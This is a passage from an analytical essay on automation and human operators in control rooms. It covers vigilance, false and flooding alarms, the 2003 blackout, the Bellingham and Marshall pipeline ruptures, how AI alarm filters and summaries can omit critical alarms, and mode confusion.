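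### Side tasks, colleagues and alarms

Operators do more during a shift than watch a blank dial. They answer the telephone, write reports, plan switching and talk to colleagues, and alarms alert them to many of the faults they might otherwise miss. It is therefore unclear how well Mackworth's experiments apply to their work.

The strongest reason for doubt is that control-room faults usually last longer than Mackworth's signals, which were double jumps that were over in a moment. An overloaded line stays overloaded until the flows change or a relay disconnects it. In 1971 Broadbent reviewed the evidence and concluded that detection does not decline during a watch when the signal stays in view. An operator who misses a lasting fault at first can still find it on the next look. The main consequence is then delay, which can be serious on a grid where operators have 15 minutes to clear some violations.

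Variety may also help, although a busier screen can keep performance steady without making it good. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, but the participants still missed many signals. When Jerison asked people to watch just three displays, their performance fell from the first signal.

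Laboratory signals are far more frequent than real failures. Mackworth showed his observers about 24 double jumps an hour, while a good controller may run for months without a serious fault. People detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer, so laboratory figures could understate how often operators miss real failures. The vigilance decrement had also appeared among trained observers on wartime patrols before it was studied in the laboratory.

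Researchers have since found that vigilance also declines over time in simulations of industrial process control, network intrusion monitoring and partly automated train driving. These simulations are closer to control-room work than Mackworth's dial, but researchers have much less evidence on professional grid or nuclear operators during long, quiet shifts.

Side tasks are unlikely to reduce complacency and may increase it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found poor monitoring only when people had other work to do. A telephone call may make a bored operator more alert, but it also gives a busy operator another reason not to look at the controller.

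Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so colleagues are not a complete safeguard either. Alarms help with faults that designers anticipated, if the alarms work and operators can understand them, but they may give no warning when a controller gradually becomes less reliable. Tan and colleagues describe how operators then have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while doing their other work.

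The objection is fairly persuasive about the vigilance decrement, which probably matters less in a varied job where faults last. It is much weaker about complacency, because the conditions that produce it are a normal part of control-room work.

### How much safety is lost

Suppose a company replaces a controller with a better one. The old controller left the operator one fault to deal with in every 100 hours, or 10 in 1,000 hours, and the operator missed 20% of them. The new one leaves only one fault in 1,000 hours, but the operator has come to rely on it and misses 70%. The number of faults that nobody handles is:

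unhandled faults = number of faults × share missed

| Case | Faults per 1,000 hours | Share missed | Unhandled faults per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| New controller | 1 | 70% | 0.7 |
| New controller, operator misses everything | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Less improved controller | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |

These figures are invented, although the two miss rates are close to those in the 1993 experiment. The difference there came from whether the automation's reliability was steady or changing, not from a tenfold drop in faults. Unhandled faults fall from 2 to 0.7, so the new controller makes the system nearly three times safer by this measure, although the fault rate alone would suggest ten times. The operator's reliance on the controller cancels much of the improvement, but the company is still better off, which is consistent with the falling accident rates that Strauch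 described.

More automation would increase the number of unhandled faults if the share of faults missed grew by a larger factor than the number of faults shrank. Here the miss rate rises 3.5 times, so the controller has to cut faults by more than 3.5 times to reduce unhandled faults. The controller in the last row of the table cuts faults from 10 to 4, a factor of only 2.5, so unhandled faults rise from 2 to 2.8.

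With a tenfold cut in faults, the number left unhandled cannot be higher than it was under the old controller. Even an operator who missed every fault would leave only one unhandled in 1,000 hours, half the original number. The number also cannot rise under any controller that cuts faults by more than a factor of five, because an operator who already misses 20% of faults can miss at most five times that share.

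The total harm could still rise, because faults differ in severity. In the example, it would rise if each fault the new controller left unhandled did more than about 2.9 times as much harm as before. This could happen if the controller dealt with all the routine faults and left only the severe ones, such as the storms and multiple equipment failures that NERC expects AI systems to hand back to operators. Noticing one of these several minutes late could do more harm than many small faults that the old controller failed to prevent.

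## How alarm systems mislead operators

Control rooms use alarms because people are poor at watching for rare faults. An alarm sounds or flashes when a reading crosses a set limit, or when a device such as a circuit breaker changes state unexpectedly. This lets operators do other work, but they come to depend on the alarms to go off when, and only when, something is wrong. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" where an operator must notice a rare event quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people.

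### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a pipeline ruptures in one shift out of every 10,000. Its leak alarm sounds in 95% of shifts with a rupture and in 2% of shifts without one. Over 10,000 shifts:

true alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200

share of alarms that are real = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 200) ≈ 0.0047

Only about 1 alarm in 210 is real, a share psychologists call the positive predictive value. It is this low because the system has 9,999 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to raise a true one. Even if the system caught every rupture, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. Cutting false alarms tenfold would help much more, but 21 of every 22 alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 10,500 shifts.

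Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) write in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have low predictive value. Designers usually make the problem worse by choosing lenient thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety work to this fail-safe approach of missing as few dangerous events as possible. The approach is reasonable for any single alarm, but operators have to deal with the false alarms from all of them.

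An operator who works 250 shifts a year for 20 years on this pipeline will hear about 100 false alarms. The chance of at least one rupture during those 5,000 shifts is about 39%, so most such operators would retire without hearing a true alarm, and nothing bad would happen when they ignored the false ones.

Ignoring the alarm could still be a serious mistake. Assuming a prompt shutdown prevents all the damage, shutting down at every alarm is worthwhile if a rupture costs more than about 210 times as much as an unnecessary shutdown, and a rupture near a town could easily cost that much. But the operator sees the cost of every unnecessary shutdown and may never see a rupture.

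### Experiments with unreliable alarms

People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The rest responded to all or none.

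Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor compromise if operators can't tell true alarms from false ones. When a quarter of alarms are true, an operator who answers a quarter of them at random makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would at least catch every real fault that set one off.

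Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond when different shares of alarms are true. In their first experiment, 56 students ordered supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. When 10% of alarms were true, participants responded to about 16% of all alarms in the second half of the session. When 70% or more were true, they responded to nearly all. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 participants ignored more than 90% of alarms.

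Manzey and colleagues consider this choice rational in their experiment because participants could not check an alarm and lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake. The choice also left participants more time to order supplies.

In a second experiment, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when participants could check an alarm against accurate data, which took about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, though the checking meant they completed fewer orders. Making the check take almost twice as long had little effect, but an additional task changed how participants responded.

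This is good evidence that operators need a quick way to verify an alarm, though they may use it less when they are busy. It is weaker evidence about how often professionals ignore alarms, because the students had little at stake and even their least reliable alarm was right about 20 times as often as the one in the pipeline example. Other experiments have also had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes one in which people ignored warnings of both high and low reliability.

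Real alarms can also be hard to check. Pipeline operators have wrongly attributed real leak alarms to column separation, as they did during the 2010 leak at Marshall, Michigan.

### Alarm floods

During a serious upset, the operator may be unable to use the alarms even if nearly all of them are true. One fault can change many readings, and each change can set off its own alarm. When a pump stops, for example, flow and pressure fall downstream, one tank fills while another empties, and equipment that relied on the pump may shut itself down.

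On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so operators kept sending liquid into the vessel. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion.

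The 275 alarms arrived at a rate of 25 a minute, or one every 2.4 seconds. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read an alarm, find the equipment on a display and decide what to do, two operators working separately could have dealt with 44 of them. The investigators also found that the alarms were poorly prioritised and the displays gave no overview of the process. An overview could have shown that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, which no single alarm made clear.

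Engineers usually set an alarm's priority by how much harm ignoring it would cause and how long the operator has to act. A tank that will overflow in three minutes should rank above a filter that needs cleaning this week. Priorities help only if few alarms rank highly. If 200 of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had been top priority, operators would still have received one about every three seconds.

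In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends documenting the operator's response to each alarm and limiting alarms to a number the operator can monitor effectively. Documenting responses helps reduce the number of alarms, because an alarm that requires no response can go into a log instead. Industry standards now set limits on alarm rates.

Software can also suppress alarms. If a reading hovers around its limit, the software can keep the alarm from sounding again until the reading falls well below the limit. It can hide alarms that engineers expect in a particular situation, such as low-flow alarms downstream of a stopped pump. Operators can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a fixed time.

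Methods that hide alarms depend on someone having correctly predicted which ones will be unimportant. Hiding a low-flow alarm is safe if a stopped pump is the only reason for the low flow. If the pipe is also leaking, the operator loses a warning of the leak.

### The silent alarms of 14 August 2003

Operators can usually trust an alarm system's silence. In the pipeline example, only about 1 silent shift in 196,000 would contain a rupture, but that figure assumes the alarm system is working.

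On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, did not know that their alarm software had stopped. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power that afternoon. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was responsible for monitoring the wider region, but its tools were not working for most of the afternoon.

The trouble at MISO began at about 12:15, when its state estimator produced a poor match between the grid's readings and its model of the network. The model wrongly showed a line as in service. While fixing this, an analyst switched off the automatic trigger that ran the program every five minutes. The analyst then ran the program manually and got a good result, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

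Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the program failed again because the model did not include another line's outage. Contingency analysis, which depends on the state estimator, did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traced the fault to a program with about four million lines of code. At 14:41 its server failed. The system moved the stalled software to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

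Both failures triggered automatic pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed it. The alarm software was still frozen, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were working again.

The operators still had other information. Their screens still received valid readings, although a display that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, called about a line that had disconnected and reconnected itself. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for this and dismissed the report.

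Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. MISO received a signal when the first line failed, but its display showed only that breakers had changed position, and its operators did not realise the line was out. Staff at other companies and a nuclear plant called FirstEnergy about signs of trouble.

An operator finally told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42. By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The loss of another line at 16:06 started the uncontrolled cascade.

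NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* observes that scores of routine alarms would normally have appeared during the roughly 90 minutes when none did. If the usual number was 40, or one every 2.25 minutes, and alarms arrived independently, a 15-minute period would pass without one about once in 800 times. Real alarms come in clusters, so quiet periods are more common than that, but a 90-minute gap should still have looked suspicious.

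When alarm software fails, operators easily overlook the missing alarms, especially while answering telephone calls. A separate device called a watchdog can detect the failure. The alarm software sends it a test signal every minute, and the watchdog sounds if the signal does not arrive. NERC lists FirstEnergy's lack of any way to detect an alarm failure among the direct causes of the 2003 blackout.

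The software failure alone was not enough to cause the blackout. NERC also blames FirstEnergy for failing to manage the trees, since three lines were extremely unlikely to fail by chance within about half an hour. It faults the company for not running contingency analysis regularly and for having no procedure for telling operators that the alarms were down. NERC argues that if the operators had known, they could have found the first failed line on their displays and would have been more receptive to outside warnings.

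### What AI filters leave out

AI alarm tools are mainly meant to reduce alarm floods. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes one for engineers who run large cloud services. The tool first removes alerts that it classes as noise, but more than a dozen critical ones can remain. A language model then uses company documents and past incident reports to summarise these, suggest where the fault lies and propose a fix. The grid alarm assistant that Kroposki describes has a similar purpose.

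An alarm filter can fail by hiding important alarms. Suppose a flood contains 1,000 alarms, of which five are important, and the filter shows the operator only 20. If it has a 95% chance of keeping each important alarm, it will hide at least one of the five in about 23% of such floods. To find a missing alarm, the operator would have to search through the 980 hidden ones.

These numbers are invented. The filter might still be an improvement, because an operator facing 1,000 alarms an hour gets one every 3.6 seconds and could easily miss more than 5% of the important ones. But that operator at least knows there are too many alarms to read, while nothing in a short, well-written summary warns the operator that important alarms may be missing.

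It is also difficult to judge whether a summary is good enough. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models that analyse computer logs, states that a summary is useful only if it stays faithful to the evidence, but one tool it covers was scored on how closely the wording of its output matched a reference text. A summary that reproduced 36 of the reference's 40 words would score 90% on a simple word count, even if the four missing words were "relief valve stuck shut".

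Instructions can cause omissions too. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, life-threatening problem. When asked for all important findings, the models reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the life-threatening problem in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When told to report only the nodule, they never mentioned the other problem.

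The results under the strictest instruction show little, since the models did as they were told. The results for the work-up request are more worrying because that request resembles an ordinary question. An operator who asks an assistant to explain an overload might not hear about a substation whose readings have frozen. However, Shin did not test control-room alarms, and the effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. The models were also older than the best ones now available, and one leading model in the wider study usually reported the hazard anyway.

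A second model with a broader instruction may catch such omissions. In Shin's test of 24 cases, a separate, open-ended reviewer restored every missing finding. Designers can also limit what the language model controls. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes a network security tool in which fixed rules make the technical decisions and a person approves the response. The language model explains alerts but cannot set their severity, choose a response or carry one out. A poor explanation therefore cannot downgrade an alert, but it can still mislead the person approving the response.

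There is little direct evidence on how well control-room operators notice these omissions. Kroposki's presentation includes no trial with operators. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would check a summary if they could open the original alarms in a few seconds. They also suggest that people might check less under a heavy workload, which is when operators most need the summary. A filter could help by always showing how many alarms it has hidden and by never hiding certain critical ones.

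Even an accurate summary depends on the data that reaches the AI. An assistant that read only FirstEnergy's alarm log would have received nothing new after 14:14 and could have described the afternoon as quiet. To detect the failure, it would have needed to compare the log with the breaker position data, which was still arriving.

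## The Bellingham and Marshall pipeline ruptures

FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms in 2003, but they could still see the grid and send commands to it. In 1999, an operator running a gasoline pipeline in Washington State could not reliably see readings or send commands for several minutes, because one computer handled both. The pipe burst during that time. In 2010, the crew of an oil pipeline in Michigan had working screens and repeated leak alarms, but took more than 17 hours to learn that their pipe had broken.

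The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both accidents. In each, the staff restarted the broken pipeline and pumped more fuel out of it.

### Bellingham, 10 June 1999

Olympic Pipe Line Company ran about 400 miles of fuel pipelines from a control centre in Renton, Washington. The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002) describes a SCADA system with two identical computers, one in use and one as a backup. The backup copied every change to the main computer's database. This helped if one computer broke down, but it also meant that bad data would reach both.

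Shortly before 3:00 p.m., an employee who was temporarily looking after the computers added records for pump vibration readings to the live database. He was a pipeline operator by trade and had no formal training in the SCADA software. Error messages began to appear at about 3:10. He checked the new records, found nothing wrong and left the control centre without warning the operators.

One of those operators was switching a delivery of gasoline from one storage site to another. Pressure normally builds in the line during a switch, and operators relieve it by starting a second pump farther along, at an unstaffed station in Woodinville. The operator sent the command to start that pump, and at 3:18:58 the computer logged that the command had failed. The computer had been collecting readings every 3 seconds. The interval then grew to about 30 seconds and, two minutes later, to more than 400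 seconds, so a pressure on the screen could be nearly seven minutes old.

The operator telephoned an electrician at another station, who shut down a pump there by hand at 3:23:34, but this did not relieve the pressure enough. At 3:24:53 the Bayview terminal, a new facility on the line, shut down automatically, and a valve at its inlet began to close to keep the high pressure out. The closing valve blocked the gasoline still arriving from the north, and between 3:27 and 3:28 the pressure just upstream of it rose from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi). At about 3:28 the pipe ruptured roughly 23 miles upstream, in Bellingham, where a contractor's digging equipment had gouged it five years before. By 3:29 the pressure at the valve had dropped to 230 psi.

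The backup computer took over at about the moment of the rupture but never worked properly. The control centre supervisor then deleted the new records, and the original computer was stable again by about 3:48.

The shutdown probably looked familiar to the operator. The Bayview valve had closed unexpectedly 41 times in the six months since the terminal opened, and each time the staff had restarted the line without trouble. The one reading that would have revealed the rupture, a sudden fall in pressure, was stored on the backup computer, which was off until 4:04. Even after that, the operator would have had to build a custom display to see it, because Olympic had not finished the screens for Bayview.

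The supervisor approved a restart. The operator reopened the valve at 4:11 and started pumps at 4:16 and 4:17. At 4:29:22 the leak-detection software issued an alert, and 90 seconds later the operator sent a command to start another pump. At about the same time, an Olympic employee on his way home phoned to report smelling gasoline at a creek. The operator began closing valves at 4:32, and by 4:34 the valves had isolated the break, about 65 minutes after the rupture.

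The NTSB thinks the operator probably interpreted the readings after the restart as column separation, which would have made the leak alert less believable. It had to infer this because the operator and the supervisor declined to speak to investigators during a criminal inquiry.

The gasoline caught fire at about 5:02 and burned along a mile and a half of creek. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns, and an 18-year-old man, probably overcome by the fumes, drowned. About 237,000 gallons had escaped. Olympic attributed a third of that to the restart, though the investigators could not determine how much the extra gasoline added to the fire.

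### Why a rupture can look like column separation

Oil in a pipeline starts turning to vapour when the pressure falls below its vapour pressure, which happens most often on high ground. The vapour forms a pocket that separates the liquid on either side, a condition that pipeline staff call column separation or slack line. Operators usually close the pocket by raising the pressure, often by pumping in more oil. If the pipe is broken, pumping in more oil makes the leak worse.

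The two are hard to distinguish with computational leak detection. Enbridge, the Canadian company that owned the Michigan pipeline, used a program called the Material Balance System. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the program combined live SCADA readings with a model of the pipe's length, diameter, valves and elevation. It calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section and compared them with the meter readings. If too much oil was unaccounted for, it raised a 5-minute, 20-minute or 2-hour alarm, with the 5-minute alarm indicating the largest leak.

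Because the software was unreliable when the pipe was not full, Enbridge had a leak-detection analyst on each shift to examine the alarms. The analyst was supposed to judge whether the software was working correctly, not whether the pipe was leaking. If the software showed vapour in the line, the flowchart required the analyst to report that the software was unreliable and let the operator decide whether to start the line. But control room staff expected the analyst to call each alarm "valid" or "false", words that did not appear in the flowchart.

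A rupture also empties part of the pipe, and the software displays the empty part as column separation. An analyst could therefore dismiss a true leak alarm because of a symptom of the leak.

### Marshall, 25–26 July 2010

Operators in Edmonton, Alberta, controlled Line 6B, which carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. On the afternoon of Sunday 25 July, one operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown. He had 29 years' experience but was requalifying after six months' leave, with an equally experienced mentor beside him.

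At 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of the shutdown, the pipe split open just downstream of the pumping station at Marshall, Michigan. The station shut down automatically, and three alarms appeared almost together. Within the same few seconds, the operator stopped the station as planned, which could have explained the alarms. By 6:03 he had also received a 5-minute leak alarm. The analyst told him at 6:05 that the cause was column separation, and the alarm soon cleared.

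The leak alarm cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, so the software had no imbalance to measure. Both the operator and the mentor told investigators that they then stopped worrying about the pressure at Marshall, which remained at zero. Enbridge's procedures treated the pressure drop, the station shutdown and the leak alarm as three separate signs of a leak, and three signs required an immediate shutdown and emergency calls to field staff. The line was already shut down, but nobody made the calls.

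The night crew took over at about 8:00 p.m. The new operator, who had three and a half years' experience, said nobody had told him about the alarms. One of the two shift leads supervising the operators said he had not heard about the leak alarm either. At 9:25 a resident called 911 about a very strong smell of gas or oil. Firefighters searched with an instrument that would probably have missed crude oil unless it was very close, and left without finding the source. Seven more people called 911 over the next 14 hours, but the emergency services did not contact Enbridge.

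The night operator restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. A 5-minute leak alarm came at 4:12, and the night analyst attributed it to column separation. Enbridge required operators to shut a line down if they could not clear a suspected column separation within 10 minutes. At 4:24 the operator reported that the 10 minutes were up and that the pressure beyond Marshall was still below 1 psi. A shift lead and the analyst told him to keep pumping.

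The other shift lead turned to a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line, and estimated that this line needed about 20 minutes. While the alarms continued, the operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that the line must have drained during the shutdown, "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." At about 5:00 he reported pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The shift lead had him stop the line at 5:03.

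These figures allow a rough mass balance for the first 56 minutes, if the pumping rate was steady:

oil pumped in ≈ 396,000 × 56/60 ≈ 370,000 gallons

oil missing ≈ 370,000 − 71,000 ≈ 299,000 gallons, or 81% of what went in

The rate probably varied as the operator started more pumps, but even at half that average, more than 60% of the oil would have been missing. Under Enbridge's procedure, a difference of more than 10% counted as a confirmed leak.

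Some of the missing oil could have been refilling the pipe. But pumping at the same rate for the 20 minutes the shift lead estimated would fill a gap of only about 132,000 gallons. A vapour pocket of that size should have closed and let the pressure rise well before 5:00, whereas a broken pipe can keep taking oil indefinitely.

At 6:35 a shift lead called the on-call supervisor and brought in the analyst. The analyst called the alarm "false," and said that the software was unreliable during column separation and that the missing oil was filling the line. The supervisor replied, "you need to try again and monitor it." The terminal operator in Sarnia was incredulous, and later told investigators that he had warned both shift leads and the analyst of a possible leak that morning.

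The second startup ran from 7:20 to 7:52. More leak alarms followed, and the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 psi. The night operator said "Something about this feels wrong" before going home. By then Enbridge had pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken line over the two startups, about five times the gap implied by the shift lead's estimate. The NTSB puts this at 81% of the 843,444 gallons released.

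The next operator looked back through the SCADA records, found the sharp pressure drop from the previous evening and told a shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. the other shift lead asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, saying "We haven't had any phone calls," and agreed to a third startup. At 11:17, before that startup began, a gas utility worker called to report oil running into a creek. Staff closed the nearest remote-controlled valves within about a minute. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

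### Why the Marshall crew kept pumping

The NTSB concluded that the night analyst had become the team's leader in practice. He had no authority over the operator or the shift leads, but he offered an explanation for the alarms and a plan to restart with more pumping power. The people above him accepted the plan. Investigators compared this with a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, in which a captain who had just returned from a long absence relied on his first officer to navigate on the ground.

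Enbridge trained its operators one at a time, with instructors playing the other roles, and never trained operators, analysts, shift leads and supervisors together. Only operators had to prove their technical competence again every three years. The NTSB found that the on-call supervisor did not know enough to question the analyst. Operators practised leak scenarios each year on a simulator that had no Material Balance System alarms, so they learned to recognise a leak from pressures alone. At least one operator and one shift lead had no training in the analyst's software.

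The staff's experience also favored the wrong explanation. Few of them had ever seen a rupture, and the night analyst said that about three of every five calls he handled in a shift were column separation. When leaks are rare, most leak alarms have other causes, so the crew's first guess was understandable. But Line 6B had had only three alarms attributed to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the ground is fairly flat. Nobody checked the alarm history or the elevation profile before accepting the explanation.

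Enbridge had the 10-minute rule because of an almost identical mistake in 1991, when staff in the same control centre blamed column separation and faulty instruments for the signs of a rupture in Minnesota and kept pumping for more than an hour. That rupture spilled 1.7 million gallons. An operator told investigators that by 2010 the staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The NTSB called this a "culture of deviance", borrowing from a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle accident. If the night crew had stopped after 10 minutes and not restarted, they would have pumped roughly 66,000 gallons into the pipeline at the rate the operator reported, about a tenth of the actual amount.

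Hollnagel and Dekker's defence of people who depart from procedures fits this case poorly. The shift lead who used the draft procedure was adapting to conditions that seemed unusual, as they would expect, but the rule he set aside was meant for times when the crew had misunderstood the conditions. The procedures were also partly to blame. Different groups had written the instructions for operators and analysts, in inconsistent language. One procedure required the crew to rule out a suspected leak within 10 minutes or shut down the line, but the instructions as a whole did not ensure that this check came first in every situation.

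The crew also treated the lack of reports from Marshall as evidence that nothing was wrong, and they didn't ask anyone there to check. Meanwhile, 911 dispatchers were telling callers that the fire department had already investigated.

### What the systems recorded and what the crews believed

| Time | What the equipment recorded | What the crew could see | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|
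| Bellingham, 3:28 p.m. | Pressure near Bayview rose to 1,494 psi, then collapsed | Old or missing readings, and no ready-made Bayview screen | Probably another routine valve closure |
| Bellingham, 4:29 p.m. | A possible leak after the restart | A leak alert | Probably column separation |
| Marshall, 5:58–6:05 p.m. | Sudden pressure loss and a large imbalance | Pressure alarms, a leak alarm that soon cleared, and zero pressure | Effects of the shutdown and column separation |
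| Marshall, 4:04–7:52 a.m. | Most of the oil missing and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | Repeated leak alarms, low pressure and the volumes pumped and received | Column separation, though the operator suspected a leak |

At Bellingham, the operator could not easily get the decisive reading until seven minutes before reopening the valve. Better information might well have prevented the restart. The Marshall crew had enough information to recognise a leak. When the shift lead stopped the line at 5:03, he knew how fast oil was going in and how little had reached Sarnia. Another display of the same numbers might not have changed the decision, since the crew already had an explanation for them.

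### Which ironies the accidents support

Bellingham is good evidence that it is dangerous to rely on one computer both to see a system and to control it. When the computer slowed down, the operator had no quick way to start a pump at an unstaffed station. The NTSB concluded that with a working SCADA system he could probably have prevented the pressure surge. Bainbridge wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously, but this computer slowed down over several minutes. The operator was running the pipeline himself when the trouble began, however, so he was not out of the loop in the usual sense. He knew which pump he needed and found a sensible substitute when the command failed.

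The Bayview case also resembles what Bainbridge called camouflage, in which automatic control hides a growing fault. A relief valve should have released excess pressure before the inlet valve had to close, but an adjustment had made it unreliable. The inlet valve kept the terminal safe anyway, so Olympic did not treat its closures as abnormal. The camouflage was only partial, because operators had noticed the problem and complained, but managers did not act.

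The Marshall rupture supports Bainbridge's point that people seldom get to practise for rare emergencies, so their training has to supply the practice. It also shows how hard it is for an operator to check software that only a specialist understands. Simple arithmetic on the volumes would have been enough, however, so checking was not an "impossible task". The leak software was right and people overruled it, so the crew did not trust the automation too much.

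Automatic shutdown on a leak alarm would have prevented most of the Marshall spill but disrupted operations. Enbridge's analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010. If each call had stopped a pipeline, the company would have had roughly three to eight shutdowns a day across its network. A rule limited to large imbalances with no rise in pressure would have caused far fewer shutdowns.

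Neither report shows that automation had eroded anyone's skill. The Bellingham operator had 16 years' experience and a strong recent appraisal. At Marshall, the analyst who ruled out a leak had spent 20 years as an operator, while a much less experienced operator suspected one. The supervisor's technical knowledge may have faded, but a move into management is as likely a reason as automation. Staff on a pipeline with no automation would also see very few ruptures.

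Damaged pipe and poor management were causes of both accidents. The NTSB lists five probable causes for Bellingham, and only one concerns the computer. The others are:

- the contractor's damage to the pipe and Olympic's poor inspection of that work
- Olympic's misreading of later inspections, which led it not to dig up the damaged section
- its failure to test Bayview's safety devices under realistic conditions
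- its failure to find out why the inlet valve kept closing

At Bellingham, an undamaged pipe would probably have withstood the surge. At Marshall, Enbridge had known since 2005 about six crack-like defects in the section that failed but had not repaired them. The control room's mistakes did not cause the Marshall rupture, but they were responsible for most of the oil spilled there.

### Later pipeline leaks

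After Marshall, the NTSB asked the federal pipeline regulator to require team training for control-room staff, while new federal control-room rules were still being phased in. Since then, controllers have still been slow to recognize some ruptures.

In October 2021, oil leaked from an underwater pipeline near Huntington Beach, California. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2023) traces the leak to a ship's anchor. The operators mistook the leak alarms for false alarms and did not stop the pumps for 14 hours. According to WorkBoat's *NTSB recommendations following 2021 oil leak off California coast* (2023), investigators found that insufficient training contributed to the delay.

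On 15 November 2023, a fitting failed on the Main Pass Oil Gathering pipeline off Louisiana, spilling about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil, more than at Marshall. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that the operator first noticed pressure changes at about 6:45 p.m., 45 minutes into a shift. The company took nearly 13 hours to shut the line down. Offshore adds that a supervisor also saw the pressure changes and a mismatch in the oil flow, but that both the supervisor and the operator doubted the data.

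According to the NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the SCADA readings at Main Pass showed signs of a leak, but more than 11 hours passed without the system alerting the operator. False alarms therefore cannot explain the delay in the way they help explain the one at Marshall. The NTSB still links Main Pass with Marshall and Huntington Beach. In all three, people saw signs of a leak, doubted them and left the pipeline running for hours.

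Three serious spills cannot show how often this happens. Investigators are much less likely to study a leak that an operator stopped within minutes, so the published cases overrepresent slow responses. But like the repeated airspeed accidents in Strauch's review, the three spills do show that the problem continued after its causes had been described in detail.

Third Coast, which owns the Main Pass pipeline, has added a leak alarm with a threshold based on past flow patterns and says it is installing leak-detection software. An alarm would have made the November 2023 leak harder to overlook. But the crews at Marshall and Huntington Beach had leak alarms and dismissed them as false.

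## Mode confusion and automation surprises

At Marshall, the leak software worked but the crew misjudged the pipe. Operators can also misjudge the controller. Many controllers have several modes, and the same command or reading leads to different actions in different modes. For example, a pump controller in automatic mode speeds up the pump when the pressure falls, while in manual mode it keeps the pump at the speed the operator last chose. An operator who thinks the controller is in automatic when it is in manual will wait for it to correct the pressure, which it won't do. The operator's mistake about the mode is called mode confusion, and the controller's unexpected action or failure to act is called an automation surprise.

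### How people lose track of the mode

Early automatic systems had few modes and changed mode only when someone told them to. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how that changed in airliners. A flight management system, the computer that can fly most of a planned route, gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It can also change mode without any action by the crew. If a pilot selects a climb so steep that the aircraft loses too much speed, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

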